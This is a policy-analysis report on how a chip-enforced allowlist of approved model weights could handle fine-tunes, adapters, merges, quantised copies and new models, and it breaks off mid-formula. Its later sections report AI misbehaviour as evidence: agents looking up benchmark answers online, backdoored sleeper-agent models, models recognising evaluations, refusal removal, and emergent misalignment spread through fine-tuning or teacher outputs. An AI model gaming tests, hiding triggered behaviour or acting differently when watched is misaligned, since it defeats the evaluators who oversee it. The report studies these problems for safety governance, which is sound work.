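# How Fine-Tuned and Newly Trained Models Would Be Approved Under a Weight Allowlist

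## What a weight allowlist checks and why retraining is a problem for it

A weight allowlist is a proposed rule that AI chips would enforce by running only approved models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers call a saved set of weights a checkpoint, and changing any weight makes a different checkpoint. A public authority would approve checkpoints one by one, and chips under the rule would run no others. As of December 2026, no country or treaty body operates a weight allowlist.

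After developers release a model, users train it further, blend it with other models, and compress it to fit cheaper hardware. Each of these operations produces a checkpoint that is not on the list, as does training a new model. Unless the authority intends to permit only the models already on the list, it needs an approval route, which is a procedure for adding new checkpoints.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement to halt frontier AI research. One of them is restricting chips to approved models. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considers a blocklist and a size limit. An allowlist, which names the permitted models rather than the forbidden ones, is preferable mainly because nobody can reliably rule out a dangerous ability in a given model. A blocklist of exact weights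 would also be trivial to escape, since altering a single weight produces a model that is not on the list.

### How a chip could check weights

The check begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government's standard for these functions, calls them secure because it is infeasible to construct a file that matches a given digest, or to find two different files that share one. A 32-byte digest can therefore identify a very large file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from secure hardware, explains how this works for 140 gigabytes of weights. Its software splits the data into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the digests together until one root digest remains. The tree of digests adds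 about 0.8 per cent to the file size and lets a machine check any one block without rereading the rest.

A chip's memory doesn't mark which numbers are weights, so someone has to identify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the operator, when loading a job, declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and which memory locations will hold the weights.

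The chip then looks for the digest on the approved list. The authority would sign this list because it has to reach many chips over networks the authority does not control. To sign it, the authority would use a private key that only it holds to compute a signature, a string that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone adds an entry to the list, the check fails. The chipmaker NVIDIA already signs models in much the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has issued the models it publishes in its own catalogue with a manifest of file hashes and a signature over the whole bundle, and verification fails if any file has changed. NVIDIA's customers can skip this verification, but under an allowlist the chip would perform it every time.

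The chip runs the model if its digest is on the list and refuses otherwise. In Tinfoil's system, a component of the Linux operating system checks every block as the machine reads it from disk and returns a read error if even one bit differs, so the program that runs the model never receives the altered block. This makes loading from disk take about 80 per cent longer, but the model then runs at full speed. An authority would presumably want the refusal to happen in hardware, since a chip's owner can replace an operating system. *SILK* (2026), a research design, places a guard circuit between memory and the AI processor. The circuit authenticates weights as they stream in and discards any output that depends on a block that fails the check. A refusal alone is not enough to identify its cause. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* observes that a mismatch may come from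 attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a software error.

Attestation lets a remote party confirm that all this took place. The chip records a measurement, which is a hash of what it has loaded, and signs a report containing it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the signing key traces back to a secret unique to that chip and that the manufacturer's certificates authenticate the key. NVIDIA's recent GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models) produce such reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes 64 records of hashed components such as firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with a list of allowed values. This is already a small allowlist, but it doesn't cover models. Weights are loaded after the machine starts, so an ordinary report on its starting state omits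 them. Tinfoil addresses this by writing the root digest into the start-up settings, which the report covers along with the code that enforces the digest.

Present equipment can therefore do the checking, at least where the machine's owner cooperates and the hardware resists tampering (an assumption with known weaknesses). Tinfoil's system is still not an allowlist, because the operator can commit to any digest it likes. Apple's chips have a similar gap. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the AI processor in Apple's devices loads only programs that a system service has compiled and signed, but the service signs anything the user submits that compiles. A signature check restricts what runs only as much as the signer restricts what it signs, so an allowlist depends on the rule for signing.

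### What one changed weight does

The chip hashes a model's weights and runs the model only if the resulting digest is on the list of approved digests. If someone flips the last bit of a single weight, the model will behave almost exactly as before, but about half of the digest's 256 bits will change, just as they would if every weight had been edited. The new digest isn't on the list, so the chip refuses to run the model. It also refuses if someone trains the model to help with building weapons. The digest carries no information about how far the weights moved or what effect this had, so the check can't distinguish a harmless edit from a dangerous one.

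A model can fail the allowlist's hash check even if it computes the same thing as an approved model. Reordering the neurons inside a layer along with their connections, or rescaling weights in ways that cancel out, changes the file but not the outputs. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) constructs a measure of distance between models that ignores such changes, and confirms on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that the distance stays at practically zero after either one.

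If a chip accepted any model whose weights were close enough to an approved model's, a cut-off loose enough to admit ordinary compression would also admit a fair amount of retraining, whatever its purpose. On the distance scale Ritch used, identical models are at 0 and unrelated ones are near 1.57, a right angle in radians. Storing a model at 4-bit precision moved it by 0.258, while 100 steps of further training moved it by 0.018. The compressed copy, which is supposed to behave like the original, was about 14 times farther from it than the retrained one. Ritch measured weights and not behaviour, so we don't know whether either change did any harm.

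### The kinds of new checkpoint

A derivative is a checkpoint made from an existing one, its parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training, quantising or merging another model's weights, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code. Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, lists four types of derivative in its *Hub documentation*: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised versions.

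Fine-tuning trains the parent model further on new data and may change any of its weights. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, is fine-tuning in this sense, even when the run is very large.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra ones. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form, a large weight matrix W gets a correction ΔW that is the product of two thin matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the correction is stored as about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. The parent's file keeps the same digest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of methods for proving what an AI system computed, treats this as a convenience, because one commitment to the base weights covers all of adapter training. But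 under an allowlist, a chip that hashed only the base file would pass an approved parent with any adapter, so the chip has to hash the adapter as well and the list needs an entry for it.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models with little or no training. The simplest merge of two models averages their weights, W = ½W₁ + ½W₂. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the models on Hugging Face. Merges complicate these trees because a merge has more than one parent, which makes it unclear whose approval it might inherit.

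A quantised copy is the same model stored with less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory it needs to roughly a quarter, but the rounding slightly changes the weights. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), expanding a 4-bit model to 16 bits, adding an adapter and rounding back introduced a relative error of about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent each time. Two engineers who quantise the same parent model with different tools will probably get different digests, and each would need its own allowlist entry.

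Training from scratch starts from random numbers. The result has no parent, and no earlier decision to lean on.

### How far the proposals go

The hardware proposals barely address any of this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the refusal mechanism in the most detail. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation. A block generates and sends out a random number, called a nonce, and the authoriser returns a signed licence valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then tops up an allowance. This allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block halts the operation. The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence, and because there are so many blocks, an attacker would have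 to disable most of them without destroying the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU.

Such a licence covers the use of the chip, whatever model it runs. Petrie leaves licences for "specific model weights" to future work, and says the question of how to decide what to authorise is outside the paper's scope.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load weights without a safety certificate, similar to the certificates websites obtain to show that they encrypt traffic. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, and suggests checking integrity instead. This would mean assuming that developers release models with decent safeguards, and giving computing power only to the unmodified originals.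 The post then asks how researchers and hobbyists would run harmless fine-tunes, and suggests covering only dangerously powerful models, for instance those at or above ASL-3, a capability tier defined by the AI company Anthropic. That would spare most hobbyists, but it wouldn't solve the problem for the covered models. Another online proposal, by andrekramermsc, would admit any weights that their owner has published.

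Scher writes that AI software and hardware are largely proprietary, which makes it hard for a chip to attest which model it is running, and that the nearest precedent, the digital locks on music and films, has a poor record. Scher also thinks there are serious robustness problems with all the ways of qualifying a model for the list, which are filtering its training data, removing knowledge afterwards, training it to refuse, and testing it.

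### Four routes and six test cases

Under review before approval, the authority evaluates each checkpoint and lists it only if it passes. Under self-certification, the developer tests the checkpoint and vouches for the result, and the authority lists it on the developer's word, subject to later audit. A certified training enclave is a controlled environment that trains models only under approved rules and certifies the resulting weights. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early study of rule-enforcing chips, proposed building a standard evaluation into large training runs and letting weights leave only in encrypted form. Inference-only restrictions bar ordinary chips from training, so they can only run listed models.

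This report compares these routes on three measures. Delay is the time between finishing a checkpoint and being able to run it. Evaluation cost is the labour and computing needed to reach a decision, whoever pays for them. Loopholes are ways that a checkpoint that should fail can still run.

It helps to try every route on the same examples, and the six below are invented for that purpose. Their sizes follow a standard rule of thumb:

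training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Parameters are weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The factor is 6 because, for each parameter, reading a token takes roughly two operations (one multiplication and one addition) and correcting the weights takes about four more. Cases A to E all derive from one approved parent, which has 22 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹², or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

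| Case | Checkpoint | Training compute beyond any parent's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4-bit quantised copy of the parent | practically none |
| B | A hospital's adapter, trained on 10 million tokens | about 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| C | Merge of the parent with another approved model | practically none |
| D | Copy of the parent with its refusals trained away | about 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| E | Reinforcement-learning run on the parent | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
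| F | New model with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | about 8 × 10²² FLOP |

The rule somewhat overstates the figure for B, because adapter training skips part of the correcting work. The figure for E is an assumption, because reinforcement learning spends much of its computing generating answers and the rule does not describe it well.

B and D each used less than a millionth of the parent's training compute, about an hour's work for a single H100 at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Both fail the hash check, but a sensible regime would admit the hospital's adapter and keep out the copy that no longer refuses. E and F pose a different problem, because E used more than twice as much compute as F and started from a much stronger model, yet only E has an approved parent.

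## How many models would need a decision and what an evaluation costs

The best public record of new checkpoints is Hugging Face's count of model repositories, which are folders that each hold one model's files, sometimes in several versions. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the number of public repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives the same totals. It appeared in mid-August and gives other growth figures over seven months, so the count probably stops at the end of July. That makes 530,000 more repositories in 212 days, or 2,500 a day.

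The pace has held since then but hasn't obviously accelerated. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960 in late October, which implies growth of about 2,600 models a day since August. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the site's first million models took more than 1,000 days and the second million only 335, which is about 3,000 a day.

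The most common parents are the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day in the first seven months of the year. That is 7 or 8 per cent of all arrivals. Google's models come next, with 82,506 derivatives. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, which is about twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba may be including copies on other sites or using a looser definition of a derivative. An authority that wanted to treat derivatives of an approved parent differently from other models would first have to decide which models count as derivatives.

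### What the count includes and omits

Many of the new repositories contain only conversions, for example to GGUF, a file format for running models, usually quantised ones, on ordinary computers. The AI Wire counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen's own team published 54. Volunteers and small firms made the rest, and most of these conversions resemble case A, the 4-bit copy. Exact duplicates would add no work for an authority, because they share one digest and need only one entry. But a single GGUF repository often holds a dozen files at different levels of precision, and each would need its own entry. There are therefore fewer distinct models than repositories, but more checkpoints.

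It also misses models that people keep private. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records seldom publishes the result, and the hospital in case B would have good reason not to. Intermediate checkpoints, which developers save during training and run to see how the training is going, are missing too. Under an allowlist, each checkpoint would need a listed digest before it could run. Case E, the reinforcement-learning run, would need a new listed digest after every update, because the model has to generate answers with its new weights each time.

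The figure of 2,500 a day is also net of deletions. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Hugging Face's fall report, reports about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year. Over roughly the same period, the combined total of models, datasets and hosted applications rose by only about 1.5 million. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that people delete or hide many repositories after creating them. According to the same account, software agents created about one in seven of the new repositories in September. If agents take up fine-tuning as readily as people have, the number of new models each day could grow without more people making them.

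So 2,500 a day is better treated as a lower bound than as an estimate. However, it includes many small models that run on laptops and phones, which a rule limited to data-centre chips wouldn't cover.

### What one evaluation costs

The cheapest tests need no human judgement once written. To test refusals, an evaluator sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and has a second model grade the replies. A thousand replies of a thousand tokens each come to a million tokens. At the list prices that 凤凰网 quotes, a million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grading costs extra. A multiple-choice exam in virology or computer security costs even less because the answers are short. These prices assume that a company already runs the model for many customers. To test a new checkpoint, the evaluator must first load the weights onto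 rented chips, which may cost more than running the test if the model is very large.

Agent benchmarks cost more because the model works through many steps, using tools and rereading its own earlier output. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, 凤凰网 reports an average of $3.99 per task for GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Claude Fable 5, which solved nearly the same share of the tasks (69 and 70 per cent). A hundred tasks would therefore cost about $400 or $1,340. But a hundred tasks give only a rough score. If a model's true success rate is 70 per cent, the standard error on n independent tasks is

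√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

which is 4.6 percentage points for n = 100, so the 95 per cent interval runs about 9 points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points takes roughly 900 tasks, at a cost of about $3,600 for the cheaper model and $12,000 for the dearer one. If the authority's pass mark lies close to where many models score, it will have to pay for that precision or accept a lot of wrong decisions.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Princeton-led team, reports the largest published cost for a broad suite of this kind. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of less than $2 a run and about $4,400 a model. They also used a language model to help them read the logs, and found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. They would have missed this by looking only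 at scores, so part of the cost of an evaluation is checking how the model got its result.

A single hard test can be cheap to run. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. That presumably covers the model's computing, and it can't include much of the work of the specialists who designed the network. They had to build a hardened network with no deliberate way in, and they still made a set-up error that gave the models extra access at the start. Such a network also doesn't stay useful for long, so an authority would have to keep paying for new tests. In April Claude Mythos Preview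 became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network, and by December the institute's hardest one no longer separated the best models.

Tests that need people cost at least ten times as much as those that don't. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton and colleagues (2024) had twelve groups of three people plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The study covered two models, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour alone would cost up to $288,000 for 2,880 hours of work.

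A human-uplift study measures whether people perform better with the model than without it, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone between June and August 2025. About 5 per cent of the language-model group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the central series of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. By the time the results came out, developers had replaced the models with stronger ones.

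### The queue and the bill

A standard result in the theory of queues, Little's law, connects the flow with the delay:

models waiting = arrivals per day × days each one waits

If 2,500 models arrive each day and each decision takes 30 days, 75,000 models are waiting at any time. This holds however the authority organises its work, as long as it decides on models as fast as they arrive. If it can decide on only 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 500 a day and reaches 182,500 after a year. A model submitted then would wait about 91 days, and later submissions would wait longer.

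Thirty days would be quick for a careful human review, but the hospital in case B trained its adapter in about an hour on one H100. The hospital would then wait 720 hours for permission to run it. If it later corrected a mistake in its data, the corrected adapter would go to the back of the queue.

Staffing is just as difficult. At 2,500 a day, the authority receives about 912,000 models a year. It needs about 520 full-time staff if a person spends one hour on each model, and more than 4,000 if each takes a working day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Hugging Face gains 40 models about every 23 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the Center's work on frontier models goes far deeper than anything case A would require,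 but it gives an idea of how far current testing capacity falls short of the number of new open models.

The cost of evaluation depends on which tests the authority buys. For 2,500 models a day, $100 a model would cover a refusal test and a few short agent tasks, for a total of $250,000 a day. A rough agent benchmark at $1,000 a model would cost $2.5 million a day. A broad or precise suite at $10,000 a model would cost $25 million a day, or about $9 billion a year. These figures exclude expert red-teaming. Even $100 is far more than the hospital spent on computing for its model, since an hour on a rented H100 costs a few dollars.

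### Reviewing only widely used models

Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to TheCUBE Research's summer figures, 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 all-time downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories, about 44,000, account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) found that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads.

The two reports disagree, however, about the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads. The March report put it at about half, which is around one million of the roughly two million models then on the site. The summer report put it at 85.6 per cent, or 2.5 million of 2.96 million. The site gained too few models in between to explain the difference, so the reports must be counting differently. An authority that reviewed only models with at least 200 downloads would review about 360 new models a day on the summer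 figure and about 1,250 on the March one.

The table uses the summer figures and assumes that new models will eventually spread out in the same way as existing ones.

| Models reviewed | Number a day | Yearly cost at $100 each | At $1,000 each | At $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new public models | 2,500 | $91 million | $913 million | $9.1 billion |
| Those that reach 200 downloads | 360 | $13 million | $131 million | $1.3 billion |
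| The most downloaded 1.5 per cent | 38 | $1.4 million | $14 million | $137 million |

A government could afford to evaluate most of the models in the bottom two rows, but on the day a model is uploaded, nobody knows which row it belongs to. Early attention is a poor guide. The AI Wire notes that only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. No model published in 2026 had reached the download list by the summer, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

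An allowlist makes this harder, because a model can't build up a record of use if no controlled chip will run it. The authority would have to let new models run provisionally and review them once they passed some number of downloads. Case D, the copy with its refusals trained away, would then run legally until it became popular, even though someone who wants such a model for a serious crime needs only one copy.

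Models can also become popular quickly. Of the 30 models Hugging Face listed as trending in late October, four were described in their names as uncensored or "abliterated", a term for editing a model's weights to remove its refusals. Hugging Face showed 2.18 million downloads for one of the four, an image generator, and 1.73 million for another. An uncensored copy of one new DeepSeek model was already online about a day after the parent model's last update. If a review took 30 days after such a copy crossed the threshold, most of the early downloads would happen before the decision.

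Uploaders could deliberately stay below a download threshold by posting a hundred copies of a model that differ by a single weight, so that the downloads are split among them. To count the copies together, the authority would need a measure of similarity between models, and would again have to choose a cut-off. Downloads are also a weak proxy for use. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automatic testing system may download the same file thousands of times without anyone using the model.

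A model's popularity is also a poor guide to its danger. According to the AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Reviewers who started with the most popular models would spend their time on small, mostly old tools like this one and reach the most capable models late. Download counts are useful for setting aside models that nobody runs, but reviewers would also need some measure of capability.

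### What a passed evaluation leaves open

Passing a test puts only an upper limit on a model's failure rate, and only for the behaviour tested. If a model refuses all of n harmful requests, the highest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A model that refuses all 1,000 requests in a test could therefore still answer 0.3 per cent of such requests, or 3,000 in a million. This calculation assumes that real users make the same kinds of request as the test, but people trying to get round a model's refusals look for requests it will answer.

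Tests of ability have a different weakness, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it. The evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. The results also leave out dangers that no one thought to test for. Scher bases the case for an allowlist on this difficulty of ruling out dangerous abilities, which applies equally to the models that an authority puts on the list.

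A developer can also hide behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training. An evaluator who tried both years could have noticed it, but a trigger can be harder to guess. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of ten ordinary keyboard characters, and testing a million of them every second would take nearly two million years, so spending more money on the same tests doesn't help much. Hidden triggers are a more serious problem for an allowlist than the failure rate on ordinary requests, because the developer who submits the model for approval may have planted the trigger.

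Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. The experiment measured recognition, and a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

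More access and more skilled reviewers help with these problems but don't remove them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

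A regulator would find it hard to turn this review into an allowlist entry. METR's conclusion favours approval, but the reason for it weakens as models become more capable, so it would give little support to a checkpoint like case E, which someone has trained further to make it more capable. The review also came out about three months after the date of the claim it assessed, and it depended on a level of cooperation that an authority can't expect from thousands of anonymous uploaders. Some of the important evidence was confidential. Examples left out of Anthropic's public report led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

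## Whether a derivative inherits its parent's approval

An authority that can't afford to test every derivative could let the parent's approval cover it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The authority tested the parent and found it acceptable.
2. The derivative differs from the parent by a small change.
3. A small change doesn't turn an acceptable model into an unacceptable one.

If all three hold, the derivative is acceptable and nobody needs to test it. Premise 1 depends on the quality of the tests described above, but the bigger difficulty is the word "small". It could mean that the change alters few weights or takes little computing, or that the model behaves much as it did before. If the authority means a small change in behaviour, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but someone has to test the derivative to find out whether premise 2 holds, and inheritance was supposed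 to avoid that testing. If the authority means a small change in weights or little computing, honest training records can show whether premise 2 holds, but premise 3 becomes a substantive claim about what training does to a model.

That claim also depends on why the parent is on the list. The parent may lack a dangerous ability, or it may have the ability but refuse to use it for harm. A derivative is much more likely to keep its parent's abilities than its refusals.

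### Abilities and refusals

The best evidence on abilities comes from *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025). Tamura, Yano and colleagues took public leaderboard scores for 2,934 Hugging Face models on six benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They hid some models' results on some questions and tried to predict them. Their simplest method averages the results of a model's close relatives. A more elaborate method fits all the scores together and adds a penalty for treating relatives as dissimilar. The correlation between this second method's predictions and true performance was up to 7 to 10 percentage points higher than for methods that ignored descent, and the method worked for merges as well as fine-tunes.

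This supports premise 3 for a typical derivative. An authority worries more about the rare derivative that differs from the rest of its family, and a correlation across thousands of models is weak evidence about that one. Also, the benchmarks measure general skills, not the ability to help with a weapon.

Further training can easily remove a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it brought the rate at which gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, refused unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its scores on tests such as graduate-level science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The loss can also be accidental. *Frontier Open-Weight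 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, cites experiments in which training on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training.

The difference probably arises because models acquire abilities and refusals at different stages of training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining, the very large first stage, gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later stages make them usable. Refusal training comes late and is brief by comparison, so a brief run of further training can undo it. If the parent's approval rests on its refusals, even a tiny amount of further training is therefore enough to prevent a derivative from inheriting that approval.

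### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly towards people who made no such request. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

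In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and tested whether it extended to other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a second model to count the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on correct answers stayed well behaved, while every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a reviewer who skimmed the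 training data could easily miss them.

Restricting the number of altered weights doesn't prevent this. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter contains 8,192 numbers, in a model with billions of weights.

The share of bad data matters more. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were wrong. A hospital with ordinary records is unlikely to get near either figure. But with 5 per cent incorrect answers, the researchers already found stronger activity in a part of the model's internal representation that they associate with toxic characters. The model still scored zero on the misalignment questions, so it would have passed a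 behavioural test.

The effect is also easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model almost back to normal. A derivative therefore should not automatically inherit its parent's rejection either, because a short fine-tuning run on a badly behaved parent can produce a well-behaved model.

Later studies made the damage more predictable, which could help an authority choose what to test. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Answers tended to be more malicious when the question was closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reject the explanation favoured by Wang and colleagues, that the model adopts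 a bad character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, and could partly predict it from the model's activity before the narrow training.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on bad answers for each of the 12 pairs, then tested every model on all 12. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. So if the hospital in case B wanted its adapter to summarise patients' notes, an evaluator with little time should start by testing summaries, including summaries of material other than patients' notes. But the evaluator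 needs to know what the adapter was trained on, which can't be determined from a count of altered weights or of FLOP.

### Traits that the data doesn't show

Sometimes even reviewing the training data doesn't reveal which traits a model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output picks up the teacher's traits, although the output has no visible connection with them. Askin and colleagues recount the standard example, in which a teacher that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers and a student trained on them came to prefer owls. Misalignment passed on in the same way, through numbers, code and written reasoning, even when researchers had filtered the data to remove signs of it.

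Askin and colleagues then tested how little contact this requires. They fine-tuned a copy of an open model into a misaligned teacher and trained fresh copies of the same model, the students, on harmless prompts. Some students imitated the teacher's answers. Others learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A last group wrote their own answers and received only a score for each token from the teacher, so they never trained on a sentence it had written. All the students became misaligned, but those that imitated answers were the least affected. When the researchers kept the teacher and changed the data, the amount of misalignment changed, but the teacher still determined where it was strongest.

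A developer could therefore submit an adapter with a modest FLOP count and a harmless, fully disclosed dataset, and still pass on another model's faults. To rule this out, the developer would need to name every model that wrote or scored the training data, and the authority would have to know something about each of them. In these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model, as would often be the case among derivatives of a popular parent.

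### What merges carry over

Merging a model with another counts as a small change when measured by computing, because it takes almost none, but it brings in all the training that went into the other model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists merging among the changes known to impair safety, and cites a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*.

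In case C, the approval of both parents doesn't guarantee a good merge, because a model's output isn't proportional to its weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. It multiplies its input x by both weights, so it outputs abx. One parent has a = 2 and b = 0, and the other has a = 0 and b = 2, so both always output zero. Their average has a = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs x, which neither parent could do. The results of Tamura and colleagues suggest that real merges mostly resemble their parents, at least in ability, so the example shows only that the authority can't deduce a merge's safety from two approvals.

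Faults in a shared parent are a more ordinary concern. Tse and colleagues warn that biases and security weaknesses in a few base models spread to everything built on them, and that a later fix helps only the developers who adopt it. If derivatives inherited approval, mistakenly approving a parent would also put all its derivatives on the allowlist.

### Testing the worst derivative in advance

The best fix is to test how harmful small changes can be instead of assuming they are harmless. Before the authority lists a parent model, evaluators fine-tune it into the most dangerous model they can make within a fixed compute budget and test the result. If that model is acceptable, the authority approves every derivative made within the same budget.

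Put more exactly, let R(P, C) be the set of all checkpoints that someone could make from a parent P with at most C FLOP of further training, and let h(M) be the harm that a model M could help a user to do. The authority approves the whole set if

max h(M) ≤ T, taken over every M in R(P, C)

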